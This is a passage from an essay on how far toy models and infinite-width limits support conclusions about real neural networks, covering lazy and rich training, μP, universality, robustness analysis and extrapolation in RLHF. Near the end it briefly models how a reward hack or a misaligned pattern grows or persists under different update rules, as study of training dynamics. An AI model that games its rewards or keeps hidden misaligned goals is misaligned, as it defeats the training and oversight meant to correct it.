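Here φ is the nonlinear function, and the weights a_i and w_i start as random numbers of size around 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the initial output about the same size for any number of neurons n. It also appears in the gradient for each w_i, so a training step moves each weight by about 1/√n. The effect of that move on the output is multiplied by another 1/√n, so each weight changes the output by only about 1/n. But training moves all n neurons in directions that reduce the loss, so together they change the output by about 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight has to move by only about 1% for the output to change by about its initial size. As n grows, the hidden neurons'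 responses to a given input change less and less during training, although the network still learns.

Researchers call this lazy training. Real networks, however, change their internal responses to suit the data, which is known as feature learning. Simon and colleagues note that linearized models cannot reproduce feature learning and often overestimate how much data a network needs.

### What an infinitely wide network could be

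Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains why limits like this one need care. He uses "approximation" for an inexact description of the target system, and "idealization" for a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties provide such a description. For a stone beginning to fall through thin air, the formula v = gt is an approximation, and a stone falling in a vacuum is an idealization. We can usually switch freely between the two, but not always. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2, so the cylinder gives the wrong ratio for long ellipsoids, however long they are.

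The lazy limit has a similar problem. As networks get wider, the change in each hidden weight tends to zero, but the change in the output does not. In a network with infinitely many neurons, the factor 1/√n would be zero and the sum over neurons would have no definite value. If no weight had moved, it is hard to see what could have changed the output. Theorists avoid this problem by describing only the output and the kernel, which both have well-behaved limits, and not the individual neurons.

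Strevens defends a similar move in population genetics. Biologists assume an infinite population to remove the effects of chance, although there is no fact about what proportion of an infinite population carries a given gene. They can instead calculate how proportions change in larger and larger finite populations, and take the limit of those changes. Norton would call the result only an approximation, whereas Strevens considers it a special, asymptotic kind of idealization. I don't think the label affects what we can infer. The limit supports conclusions about the quantities that survive it, here the output and the kernel, but not about individual neurons.

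We can also take the limit by dividing the sum by n rather than √n and raising the learning rate in proportion to n. The gradient for each weight is then about 1/n, so each step moves a weight by about 1, and the n neurons together again change the output by about 1. The hidden responses now change no matter how wide the network is. This is called rich training, and its drawback is that the output at the start shrinks to zero as the network gets wider.

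A real network has a finite width and could belong to either series. Simon and colleagues illustrate this by reproducing an experiment on a network with 200 hidden neurons, in which the sum is multiplied by α/n. At that width, the lazy scaling corresponds to an α of √200, or about 14. When α was 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions that mattered for the task. When α was 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. To justify treating a network as linear in its parameters, one therefore has to know how its output is scaled as well as that it is very wide.

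### Tuning small networks to train large ones

The rich limit has had a practical payoff. Developers have to choose a learning rate before training, and a search for the best one is expensive on a large model. A line of theory called Tensor Programs writes the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^c$$

and asks which exponents keep training well behaved as the width grows. In the two-layer example with the 1/n factor, c is 1, so a network of width 20,000 needs 100 times the learning rate of one with width 200, while η₀ stays the same. According to Simon and colleagues, every choice of scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial leads either to frozen features or to features that evolve. The choice that lets them evolve is the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

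If μP is right, developers can find a good η₀ on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. Simon and colleagues show this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the standard scaling, but stayed nearly constant under μP. This is a successful prediction of a size, the most demanding of the four kinds of conclusion, even though it was derived from a limit that no real network reaches.

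The theory does not fully explain why transfer works, though. It describes infinite width, but a real model's width is far smaller than the size of its dataset, so transfer works only if the best settings stop changing at fairly modest widths. Several recent studies suggest that they do, because a few statistics that seem to govern the best settings converge quickly as width grows. How to scale depth is less clear. To keep a very deep network stable, one can divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by its square root, which for 100 layers means dividing by 100 or by 10. The two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more. Models with many specialized subnetworks, or experts, can also grow in the number, size and sparsity of their experts. Finally, μP transfers training settings,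 but it does not imply that a wide model will acquire the same behaviours as a narrow one.

### Why fine-tuning is a different case

So far, linearizing in the parameters has looked like a poor description of real training. The picture changes if the network is already trained. Suppose that u starts at 1 and fine-tuning has to move it to 1.05. The kernel rises only from 2 to 2.1, and treating it as constant does little harm:

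| Task in the two-weight network | Growth of the kernel | Time to halfway, full network | Time to halfway, linearized |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, u from 0.001 to 1 | 1,000-fold | 3.45 | 346 |
| Fine-tuning, u from 1 to 1.05 | 5% | 0.342 | 0.347 |

The omission is the same in both rows, but the rows differ in how far the network has to move relative to where it starts. A pattern that the first round of training barely affected would still have a u near 0.001, so fine-tuning on it would belong in the top row.

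There is some evidence that language models resemble the bottom row. Simon and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that fine-tuning happens in a nearly linear regime. In one, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned models on tasks phrased as text to complete. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) summarizes their finding by saying that the models behaved consistently with the kernel's predictions.

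Tomihari extends the analysis to reinforcement learning, using a kernel recalculated from the model's current parameters. One part of this kernel compares the vectors that represent two contexts just before the model's final layer. In two models, with 2.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, these vectors pointed in similar directions even for different samples, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 would mean the same direction). Tomihari proves that, if no pair of vectors has a negative inner product, this part of the update from a rewarded output boosts the sampled token most in every context. This could explain why models become more confident, and their outputs less varied, during reinforcement learning.

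That is weaker evidence of linearity than it may appear, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough step. Tomihari's formula for a single update would therefore hold in pretraining too. A whole run can be treated as linear only if the kernel stays roughly constant throughout, and Tomihari's other results suggest that it doesn't. The final layer, which turns those vectors into scores for tokens, changed faster than the rest of the model, and training it before the other parameters made reinforcement learning faster. Tomihari proposes that this is because the model gets a more informative kernel early on, which could not happen if the kernel were constant.

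### Explaining how something happens or how it could

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) divides toy models by whether they are embedded in a well-confirmed theory. A model of the Sun and one planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, which specifies how to add the other planets and therefore how inaccurate the simple orbit is. The model can show how the Earth actually moves if the theory justifies the simplifications and the explanation remains approximately true. Schelling's model of segregation is autonomous, meaning it is not embedded in such a theory. Its residents move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour, and segregated districts form. This shows that segregation *could* arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that it arose this way in Chicago.

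Deep learning has no theory with the standing of Newtonian mechanics, but the equations of training are known exactly and can partly fill that role by showing what linearization in the parameters leaves out. The missing terms come from the network's second derivatives, and an experimenter can measure how much the kernel changes during a run. If it hardly changes during fine-tuning, the linearized model gives an approximately true account of how that run changed the model's outputs. But linearization can't explain how the model acquired its features in pretraining, because it leaves out changes to those features.

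For large language models, the deep linear network is closer to Schelling's model. It shows that abilities could appear one after another, each with a fairly sudden rise, even if the data and the learning rate never change. To show that this explains when a particular ability appeared, someone would have to identify the corresponding pattern in the training data, measure its strength and predict the timing. Saxe and colleagues could do that for a three-layer tanh network because they could compute the correlation matrix and its modes.

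## Minimal models and the argument from universality

A deep linear network still has layers and trains by gradient descent, like the networks it stands for. Some successful models in physics have far less in common with their targets. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that such models can help explain what real systems do because a separate argument shows that the differences don't matter. A similar argument about neural networks would be very useful for supporting premise 3, that nothing else in the target blocks or swamps the toy's mechanism. This premise is hard to support because nobody can list everything a toy leaves out. A proof that whole classes of detail are irrelevant would make the list unnecessary.

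### A fluid with six directions

The main example in Batterman and Rice's *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) is the lattice gas automaton, a very simple simulation of a fluid. Point particles sit on a hexagonal lattice. At each tick, every particle moves one step in one of six directions. If particles meet at a point and their momenta cancel out, they turn by 60 degrees. Real molecules have size, move in any direction and interact in much more complicated ways. Yet with thousands of particles and steps, the smoothed-out motion closely resembles that of a real fluid. In a pipe, for example, the momentum follows a parabola that peaks in the middle, as it does in smoothly flowing water.

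Batterman and Rice's reasoning about this case has four steps.

1. The lattice gas helps to explain patterns of flow that many fluids share, although it misdescribes what fluids consist of and how their parts interact.
2. The features it shares with real fluids cannot be the whole explanation, because citing them leaves open why they matter and other features do not.
3. A mathematical procedure called renormalization shows that the other features make no difference to the pattern.
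4. The same procedure puts the lattice gas and real fluids in one universality class, which entitles physicists to use the lattice gas in explaining how fluids flow.

Renormalization replaces each small block of a system with an average, rescales the result and repeats. Each round discards some detail, so systems that start out different can arrive at the same description, called a fixed point, which further rounds leave unchanged. Systems that arrive at the same fixed point form a universality class. The fluids in the same class as the lattice gas share three features: particles affect only their neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction.

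The last condition rules out a lattice gas on a square lattice, which looks just as reasonable and also conserves particles and momentum. In a lattice gas, how a current carries its own momentum depends on the sum of cos⁴ of the angles between the current and the lattice directions. With six directions, this sum is 9/4 whichever way the current points. On a square lattice, which has four directions, it is 2 for a current along the lattice and 1 for a current along the diagonal. The square model therefore has preferred directions that averaging cannot remove.

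### How averaging removes details

Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* cites a more familiar case of universality, the central limit theorem. Here the proof that details don't matter takes only a few lines. Take two independent draws, X₁ and X₂, from a distribution with mean zero, and combine them:

$$X' = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is one round of renormalization, because one variable replaces two and the division by √2 keeps the variance the same. The shape of a distribution can be summarized by a list of numbers κ₂, κ₃, κ₄ and so on, its cumulants. κ₂ is the variance, κ₃ measures lopsidedness, and κ₄ reflects how heavy the tails are. The cumulants of independent variables add up, and dividing a variable by √2 divides κ_k by 2^(k/2), so

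$$\kappa_k' = 2^{\,1-k/2}\,\kappa_k$$

Each round leaves the variance unchanged, multiplies κ₃ by about 0.71, halves κ₄, and shrinks the higher cumulants even faster. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 draws, κ₃ is down to 1/32 of its original value and κ₄ to 1/1,024. The bell curve is the distribution in which all cumulants beyond the variance are zero, so every distribution with these cumulants, including that of a coin flip, approaches it and belongs to its universality class. A longer proof requires only a finite variance.

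The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), looks like a bell curve but belongs to a different class. Its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and the average of any number of draws has the same distribution as a single draw. About 6% of draws lie more than 10 from the centre, and so do about 6% of averages of a million draws. If the draws had a variance of 1, such an average would typically be within about 0.001 of the mean. Rice's summary applies the theorem to any independent random sample and omits the requirement that the variance be finite.

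A system can also belong to a class and still be far from the fixed point. Discarding all Cauchy draws beyond ±1,000,000 makes the variance finite, which moves the distribution into the bell curve's class. But the chance that a thousand ordinary Cauchy draws include one that large is less than 0.1%, so the average of a thousand draws from the shortened distribution still behaves almost exactly like a single Cauchy draw. Applying theorems about infinitely many draws or neurons to a finite system therefore requires some estimate of how quickly such systems approach the limit. Heavy tails also matter in RLHF, where a reward model's errors can have them.

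### What does the explaining

Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) makes three objections to Batterman and Rice, and McKenna answers them in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*.

Lange first argues that if sharing a class with water allows the lattice gas to explain water, it should equally allow water to explain the lattice gas, but scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a messy real system. McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one of them. They explain it by showing that the details are irrelevant, and the model alone explains nothing. This answers Lange but narrows the claim, because anyone interested in one particular fluid still has to show that it belongs to the class.

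Lange also argues that reaching the same fixed point is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice's account turns into the kind of view they reject, in which a model explains because it represents the relevant features accurately. McKenna grants that the shared fixed point can be called a common feature. But that feature doesn't specify how accurate a model has to be, so it doesn't play the role that common features play in the rival view.

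The remaining dispute is about how much an explanation has to include. Batterman and Rice require an account of why the shared features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant and why such different systems have those features in common. Lange holds that if a fluid's symmetry explains its flow, the explanation is complete even if nobody knows why the fluid is symmetrical. McKenna responds that without such an account, the match between lattice gas and fluid might be a coincidence, and engineers would not know how far to rely on it. They could still use the model to predict the fluid's behavior, but not to explain it.

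Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, sides with Lange. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. Their shape explains the pattern, even for someone who cannot say why colour is irrelevant or why apples and bowling balls are both round. In Povich's view, a model explains if it accurately represents the features the behaviour depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. Renormalization helps scientists find those features but is not a separate kind of explanation.

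Povich adds that renormalization shows that details are irrelevant but not why. The calculation with cumulants suggests that this is too strong, since the rate at which each detail shrinks looks like a reason it stops mattering. Povich concedes that the distinction is blurry for the lattice gas. His point holds better for the features that remain. The calculation can't explain why a real quantity has a finite variance, and renormalization can't explain why water has no preferred direction. Liquid crystals do have one, often because their molecules are rod-shaped, and the standard equations of flow need extra terms to describe them. Physicists have to study a fluid to find out whether it is in the class.

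Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later paper by Rice, still maintains that modellers often explain a pattern with a minimal model whose class includes systems with very different causes. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede 2023) notes that the parties agree that minimal models represent their targets but disagree about how they explain them. On either view, a conclusion transfers to the target only if the omitted details are irrelevant to it and the target has the features the model keeps. The lattice gas shares a class with real fluids, which supports conclusions about their flow, but Duede warns that treating it as a detailed picture of a fluid would lead to false conclusions about what fluids consist of.

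### Universality without a derivation

Rice's own later view relies even more heavily on universality. He shares the holistic view that a model's idealizations often cannot be separated from its accurate parts. In statistical mechanics, for example, the mathematics produces a sharp phase transition such as boiling only if the number of particles is infinite, so physicists can't treat the infinity as a harmless addition to a model that already works. Rice proposes that they can still justify the model by showing that it is in the same universality class as real fluids.

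However, he defines universality more broadly than the fluid example suggests, as similar large-scale behaviour in physically different systems. One of his examples is meltwater ponds on Arctic sea ice. Researchers found that when a pond reaches about 100 square metres, its outline changes from simple to highly convoluted, and its fractal dimension rises from 1 to about 2. They saw the same change across a very large number of observed and simulated ponds. Its resemblance to phase transitions led them to borrow mathematical methods from the study of composite materials. The evidence for universality in this case was the pattern itself rather than a proof that the details of melting are irrelevant.

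Universality in this broad sense gives much weaker support for an inference from a toy to a target. If being in the same class means only that two systems behave alike, we have to know how the target behaves before we can put it in the class. Rice allows a class with a single model and a single target, where the claim of universality just restates the conclusion. A pattern observed in many systems is better evidence, because it gives us some reason to expect the same in the next similar system. But we can't tell from the pattern alone which differences would break it. Someone who had averaged only coin flips, dice rolls and people's heights would wrongly expect averages of Cauchy draws to behave the same way.

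Derivations are also rarer outside physics. Batterman and Rice extend their account to R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females, but Povich points out that they don't say what method would replace renormalization there.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think deep learning will turn out to be more like physics. They propose a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, rather than the path of each weight. Their evidence includes solvable networks, infinite limits, rules for scaling the learning rate, simple empirical laws, and phenomena that recur across very different systems. They reason that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems share, and so should be simpler to explain than the full detail of any one system.

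Some phenomena recur across different kinds of networks. Convolutional networks and transformers process images differently, but perform about equally well when developers match their computing power, data and training methods. Image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and better. Some of these similarities may come from regularities in the data, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages.

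Simon and colleagues say that a precise version of the claim about representations, which they don't yet have, would give confidence that a theory developed for one model transfers to others. They list identifying the "representation universality classes" as an open problem. A 2026 study found that the apparent convergence of representations depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

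Simon and colleagues also answer several objections to the project. One is that decades of work have failed to produce a theory. They reply that the large networks that show these regularities are recent, that the field has grown, and that other sciences took decades too. Another objection is that the data need a theory more than the networks do, and they answer that both theories are necessary. A third is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They think it more likely that people working with AI will make the breakthroughs, and add that human oversight of AI would benefit from a theory people can follow.

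Simon and colleagues answer two criticisms that also apply to toy models. The first is that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a language model. They agree that a full theory is a long way off, and defend "local theories" of particular components, such as the rules for transferring learning rates. The second is that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters. They reply that researchers can study deep learning at levels comparable to physics, biology and psychology, and that learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. So even a successful learning mechanics might not let researchers predict whether a model will learn to cheat at its tasks.

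They also expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory that works for realistic ones. This is a difficulty for toy models, because a network small enough to draw may be one of the exceptions.

Others put less hope in a single theory. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes deep learning theory as "plural rather than unified by a single theorem", and asks theorists to state what each theory explains, what it assumes and where it no longer applies. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, is more critical. He complains of a "transfer gap", in which theorists prove results in idealized limits that rarely predict anything observable in real models, so experiments can't refute them. In his view, researchers should work out what observable effect an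 idea would have in a modern network, then design an experiment to look for it.

Diaz-Rodriguez's example is the network that is linear in its parameters. If the approximation carries over to ordinary networks, their predictions should match those of their linearized versions early in training. The match should be closer in wider networks and worsen as the networks' features change. Researchers tested this on image classifiers by training both versions and comparing them. He also recommends negative controls, in which researchers change something that should make no difference if the idea is right. For a toy model, changing an omitted detail directly tests whether it is irrelevant, without requiring a universality class.

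This disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Simon and colleagues also want predictions that experiments can check, and they admit that no unified framework exists for networks that are nonlinear in both their data and their parameters. The main difference is that they expect theorists will eventually be able to predict which details matter for a whole family of networks, while the more cautious view is that researchers will have to keep finding this out one idea at a time.

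### What theorists can derive about pretraining

The best-known regularity in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is the scaling law. Within a family of architectures, the final loss falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the computing power. The part of the loss that more parameters can remove is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is the scaling exponent.

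A derivation would supply the exponent, as the central limit theorem does when it implies that the spread of an average shrinks as n^(−1/2) for every distribution with finite variance. In deep learning, researchers measure the exponent α from a series of training runs. Simon and colleagues report that no framework can reliably predict α across realistic settings, although recent work has made some progress. It seems to depend largely on the data, and perhaps on the architecture and optimizer. Scaling laws are therefore universal only in the loose sense that many systems follow a power law, with exponents that vary from system to system.

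Theorists have derived stronger results for infinitely wide networks. One concerns the random initial output weights a_i. Under lazy scaling, the network's initial output is a sum of many independent terms divided by √n, so the central limit theorem applies. In the limit, the initial output and the kernel depend on the a_i only through their variance, and together they determine the rest of training. It makes no difference whether the initial weights come from a normal distribution with variance 1 or from coin flips between +1 and −1.

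The same detail can matter under rich scaling, in which the network learns features. Each hidden weight moves appreciably, by an amount proportional to its a_i, and the kernel comes to depend on the average of a_i⁴. That average is 3 for the bell curve but 1 for the coin flips, so the two networks can train differently. The proof that this detail is irrelevant therefore holds only in the other limit, which is less realistic.

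To apply any such result to a real network, theorists must also assume that the network is close enough to the limit. Simon and colleagues call a general version of this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a practical network as a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. Evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that developers could not get any other way would refute the hypothesis. Some choices may matter even in very large networks. For instance, different optimizers can lead to solutions with different geometry.

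### What theorists can derive about RLHF

In RLHF, derivations of this kind exist inside toy models. Geodesic left open whether its results would change with more than three actions, but the growth of an early lead would not. Under exact gradients, if two actions have the same reward r and probabilities p₁ and p₂, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities still changes at a rate of (p₁ − p₂)(r − R̄), where R̄ is the average reward. Other actions enter only through R̄, so with any number of actions, the more probable of the two pulls further ahead as long as r is above average.

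Adding a KL penalty changes the outcome. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β), so outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference policy π_ref. In the earlier example, which had no penalty, the first action ended with all the probability. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy is the starting policy, (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the two successful actions end at about 75% and 25%. Any penalty above zero preserves this 3-to-1 ratio in the end, although a run with a tiny penalty can look like a run without one for a long time. Some recent recipes omit the penalty, so the toy result may apply to one language model and not to another.

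These derivations do not extend to language models, whose outputs share parameters, and no known universality class contains both the three-action model and a language model in training. Simon and colleagues' examples of universal phenomena do not include RLHF, and they list reinforcement learning as one area where theorists might yet extend solvable models.

Researchers have observed some regularities across models, but on a small scale. The Alice persona displaced the Bob persona in all four of Barzdukas and colleagues' models, but only after fine-tuning had installed both. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the winning format depended on the size of the model, so size was a relevant detail.

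## Robustness, and extrapolating from small systems to large ones

Without a proof of universality, modellers can change a model's assumptions one at a time and check whether its conclusion still holds. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. It compares toy models with one another, so modellers need a further argument to connect them to the target system. For neural networks, that argument often relies on models of intermediate size.

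### Agreement among false models

The ecologist Richard Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, he wrote, the result is a robust theorem, and "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

He also gave an example of a result that fails the test. In the logistic model, a population x grows at the rate rx(K − x)/K, where K is the number the environment can support. If K fluctuates, a high r can lower the average population, because the population falls faster whenever it exceeds K. But if K is constant and predators remove animals at the rate px, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 100 and p is 0.1, it settles at 50 when r is 0.2 and at 90 when r is 1.

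Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, sets out the procedure in more detail. The modeller looks for a prediction that a varied group of models share, identifies the common structure that produces it, interprets that structure as a claim about real systems, and then tests what would break the link. His example is a model of prey V and predators P:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

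Over time, the prey population averages V = m/(ab) and the predator population averages P = r/a, so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r, the growth rate of the prey, and raises m, the death rate of the predators. The ratio therefore falls, leaving relatively more prey, a result known as the Volterra principle. If the environment can support only K prey, the ratio becomes (rb/m)(1 − m/(abK)), which a pesticide still lowers. The original model also predicts that both populations oscillate forever, but the version with finite K does not.

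Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If at least one model in the set is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the shared implication may be false too. It may reflect "something common among the frameworks", such as a false assumption, rather than the world (quoted in Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, *Robustness analysis*, 2023).

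Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that each model combines a common core C with a variable part V₁, V₂ and so on. If C together with each V implies the result R, and the Vs cover all admissible alternatives, then C alone implies R. C itself still needs support from observation. Weisberg likewise treats a robust theorem as a conditional that holds other things being equal. Applying it to a real system requires evidence that the common structure is present and that nothing overrides it. These are premises 2 and 3, which robustness analysis does little to establish.

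In 2025, Orzack and Sober, with McLoone, argued that existing defences of robustness analysis treat logical truths as evidence. Whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic, they argued, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that modellers are not perfect reasoners. He argues that if they derive the Volterra principle without assuming that prey cannot hide, they can reasonably become more confident that the models' core assumptions are responsible for it. He calls this non-empirical confirmation, and agrees that it doesn't increase the direct support that data give to the result. Dethier goes further, arguing that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement among experiments.

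Whoever is right, the core needs support from outside the models. Failures of robustness are easier to interpret because they reveal an assumption the conclusion depends on.

### Changing the update rule

We can test the robustness of Geodesic's three-action model by keeping the actions and rewards but changing the update rule.

Gradient ascent looks for the steepest increase in reward per unit of change in the logits. The natural gradient instead measures distance by how much the policy changes. For the softmax, a matrix F, with entries p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere, converts one measure into the other. The ordinary gradient is F multiplied by the list of rewards. The natural gradient multiplies this by the (pseudo-)inverse of F, which removes the probabilities. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves for the general case, each logit then moves by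 its advantage:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, so their logits change by the same amount and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. This removes the rich-get-richer effect. For example, with rewards (1, 1, 0), one step at a learning rate of 1 takes the policy (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) to about (0.483, 0.161, 0.356), and the first action is still three times as likely as the second.

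A third rule reverses it. Suppose the adjustable numbers are the probabilities themselves, and training moves them uphill while keeping their sum at 1. Actions with equal rewards then gain equal amounts, so the gap between them stays at 0.2 and their ratio shrinks. The three rules give these results in the limit of small steps:

| Adjustable numbers and update | Ratio of the two successful actions | Their shares when failure is down to 1% |
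|---|---|---|
| Logits, ordinary gradient | Grows from 3 without limit | 95% and 4% |
| Logits, natural gradient | Stays at 3 | 74% and 25% |
| Probabilities, ordinary gradient | Shrinks from 3 to 1.5 | 59.5% and 39.5% |

An early lead therefore grows because logits are combined with the ordinary gradient, and rewarding two actions equally is not enough to make it grow. Under all three rules, the action that starts ahead still stays ahead, and the final mixture depends on the starting one. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* extends the natural-gradient result to sequences of decisions.

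That 2024 paper proves that if several policies earn the maximum reward, natural-gradient training in very small steps ends at the one closest to the starting policy, by a measure of distance that fits the natural gradient.

The strength of this dependence matters for hidden motivations. In the run that starts with the aligned pattern at 0.19 and the misaligned one at 0.01, removing the failing pattern would leave the misaligned one with a probability of almost zero under the ordinary gradient, 5% under the natural gradient and 41% if training adjusts the probabilities directly.

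Rarity also delays a hack less under the natural gradient than under the ordinary gradient. With rewards of 1 for the hack and 0.8 for faithful work, each natural-gradient step at a learning rate of 1 multiplies the ratio of hacking to faithful work by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Once failures are gone, the hack takes about 20 steps to grow from 2% to 50%, and 31 steps to get there from 0.2%. The ordinary gradient took 140 and 1,280 steps. Step counts under the two rules are not directly comparable, but making the hack ten times rarer multiplies the delay by nine under the ordinary gradient and adds only about 12 steps under the natural gradient.

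All three versions assume that each action has its own adjustable number, which is false of language models. Their agreement that the leader stays ahead is therefore open to Orzack and Sober's objection, and doesn't show what happens when outputs share parameters.

### Putting the sampling back

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) describe the natural gradient as the prototype for several practical methods, including PPO, which developers have often used for RLHF. They also found that the natural gradient behaves differently when training relies on samples.

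In their version, the policy draws one action, and the update divides that action's reward by its probability. The average update is correct, but single updates can be very large. Suppose that faithful work, with a reward of 0.8, has a probability of 1%, and the learning rate is 0.1. Drawing it once raises its logit by 0.1 × 0.8/0.01 = 8, which takes its probability to about 97%. The policy then seldom draws the better action, so it has little chance to recover. Mei and colleagues call this a "vicious circle" and prove that any action has some chance of ending up with all the probability.

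With sampling, the ordinary gradient does converge to the best action in probability, which makes it the better choice, although the natural gradient looked better with exact gradients. In that exact setting, the gap to the maximum reward shrinks exponentially fast under the natural gradient and in proportion to 1/t under the ordinary gradient, where t is the number of steps. The proofs assume a single best action, positive rewards and no noise in the rewards, so they do not cover a tie. But the same feedback could plausibly break a tie, and the natural gradient would then keep the ratio fixed only on average or in the limit of many samples.

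*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes similar feedback in diffusion language models, which can reach the same text by different routes. Every route gets the same reward, but one that comes up slightly more often early on gets more updates, which makes it even more frequent. The paper presents this as a mechanism that may operate in practice, not as a theorem about exact gradients.

In experiments on language models, reinforcement learning does narrow what the models produce. Tomihari measured a steady fall in the entropy of the first token and less variety in meaning and style. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity collapsed under policy gradients and that Q-learning reduced this collapse. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model started with a few successes concentrated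 on a few mathematics problems, and ordinary training collapsed towards those problems. Sampling from a modified policy that produced more varied successes delayed or prevented the collapse.

The last result fits the idea that training neglects whatever is rare at the start. A general loss of diversity is less informative, because all three update rules predict it. In the example above, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0, 0.56 or 0.67, depending on the rule, because failures disappear. To tell the rules apart, we have to track the ratio between two equally rewarded strategies. Barzdukas and colleagues measured such a ratio once, and it rose, which favours the ordinary gradient.

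### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face the same problem when they test a chemical on animals. To know that a rat is a good model for humans, they seem to need to know already how the chemical affects humans, in which case they would not need the rat. Daniel Steel describes this as the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

Steel's solution is to compare the mechanism stage by stage, and only where differences are likely to matter. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats far more readily than in mice. Researchers can compare how rats, mice and humans process the poison without giving it to people. Mice are much better at detoxifying the dangerous compound the body makes from it, and humans resemble rats more closely at that stage, so the rat is the better guide. Steel adds that late stages are the most useful to compare, because any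 earlier difference that matters should show up there too. This fails if something affects the outcome without passing through the stage being compared.

For the three-action model, a suitable late stage is the change in the ratio between two equally rewarded strategies over a short stretch of training. The optimizer, sampling and parameter sharing all affect that ratio. An experimenter could measure this change over a few hundred steps without knowing how the full run ends. The change could still reverse later, for example if a rare strategy improves with practice.

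### Can an experiment on one system confirm a claim about another?

Physicists have taken this kind of inference much further. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit faint radiation, which nobody can observe directly. But sound cannot travel upstream in a fluid that flows faster than sound, and the equations for this resemble those for light near a black hole. In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017), Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argue that detecting the corresponding radiation in a fluid could confirm Hawking's prediction, provided there are independent reasons to think the effect does not depend on what the system is made of.

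Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich reply in *What We Cannot Learn from Analogue Experiments* (2021) that this argument begs the question. Experiments on the fluid are informative about black holes only if black holes obey the same equations as the fluid. That is part of what needs confirming, and experiments on the fluid cannot establish it.

Extrapolating from small language models is easier to justify than extrapolating from fluids, because developers know that large models follow the same kind of training equations. But they don't know whether differences in size, data and method affect the result.

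Bayes' rule gives a way to express how much an experiment on a stand-in can contribute:

$$\frac{P(\text{target has } B \mid \text{toy shows } B)}{P(\text{target lacks } B \mid \text{toy shows } B)} = \frac{P(\text{target has } B)}{P(\text{target lacks } B)} \times \frac{P(\text{toy shows } B \mid \text{target has } B)}{P(\text{toy shows } B \mid \text{target lacks } B)}$$

Suppose we start at even odds that the target has B, and that the toy has a 90% chance of showing B if the target has it and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Seeing B in the toy multiplies the odds by 1.125, which raises the probability that the target has B from 50% to only 53%. If the 80% were 30%, the probability would rise to 75%.

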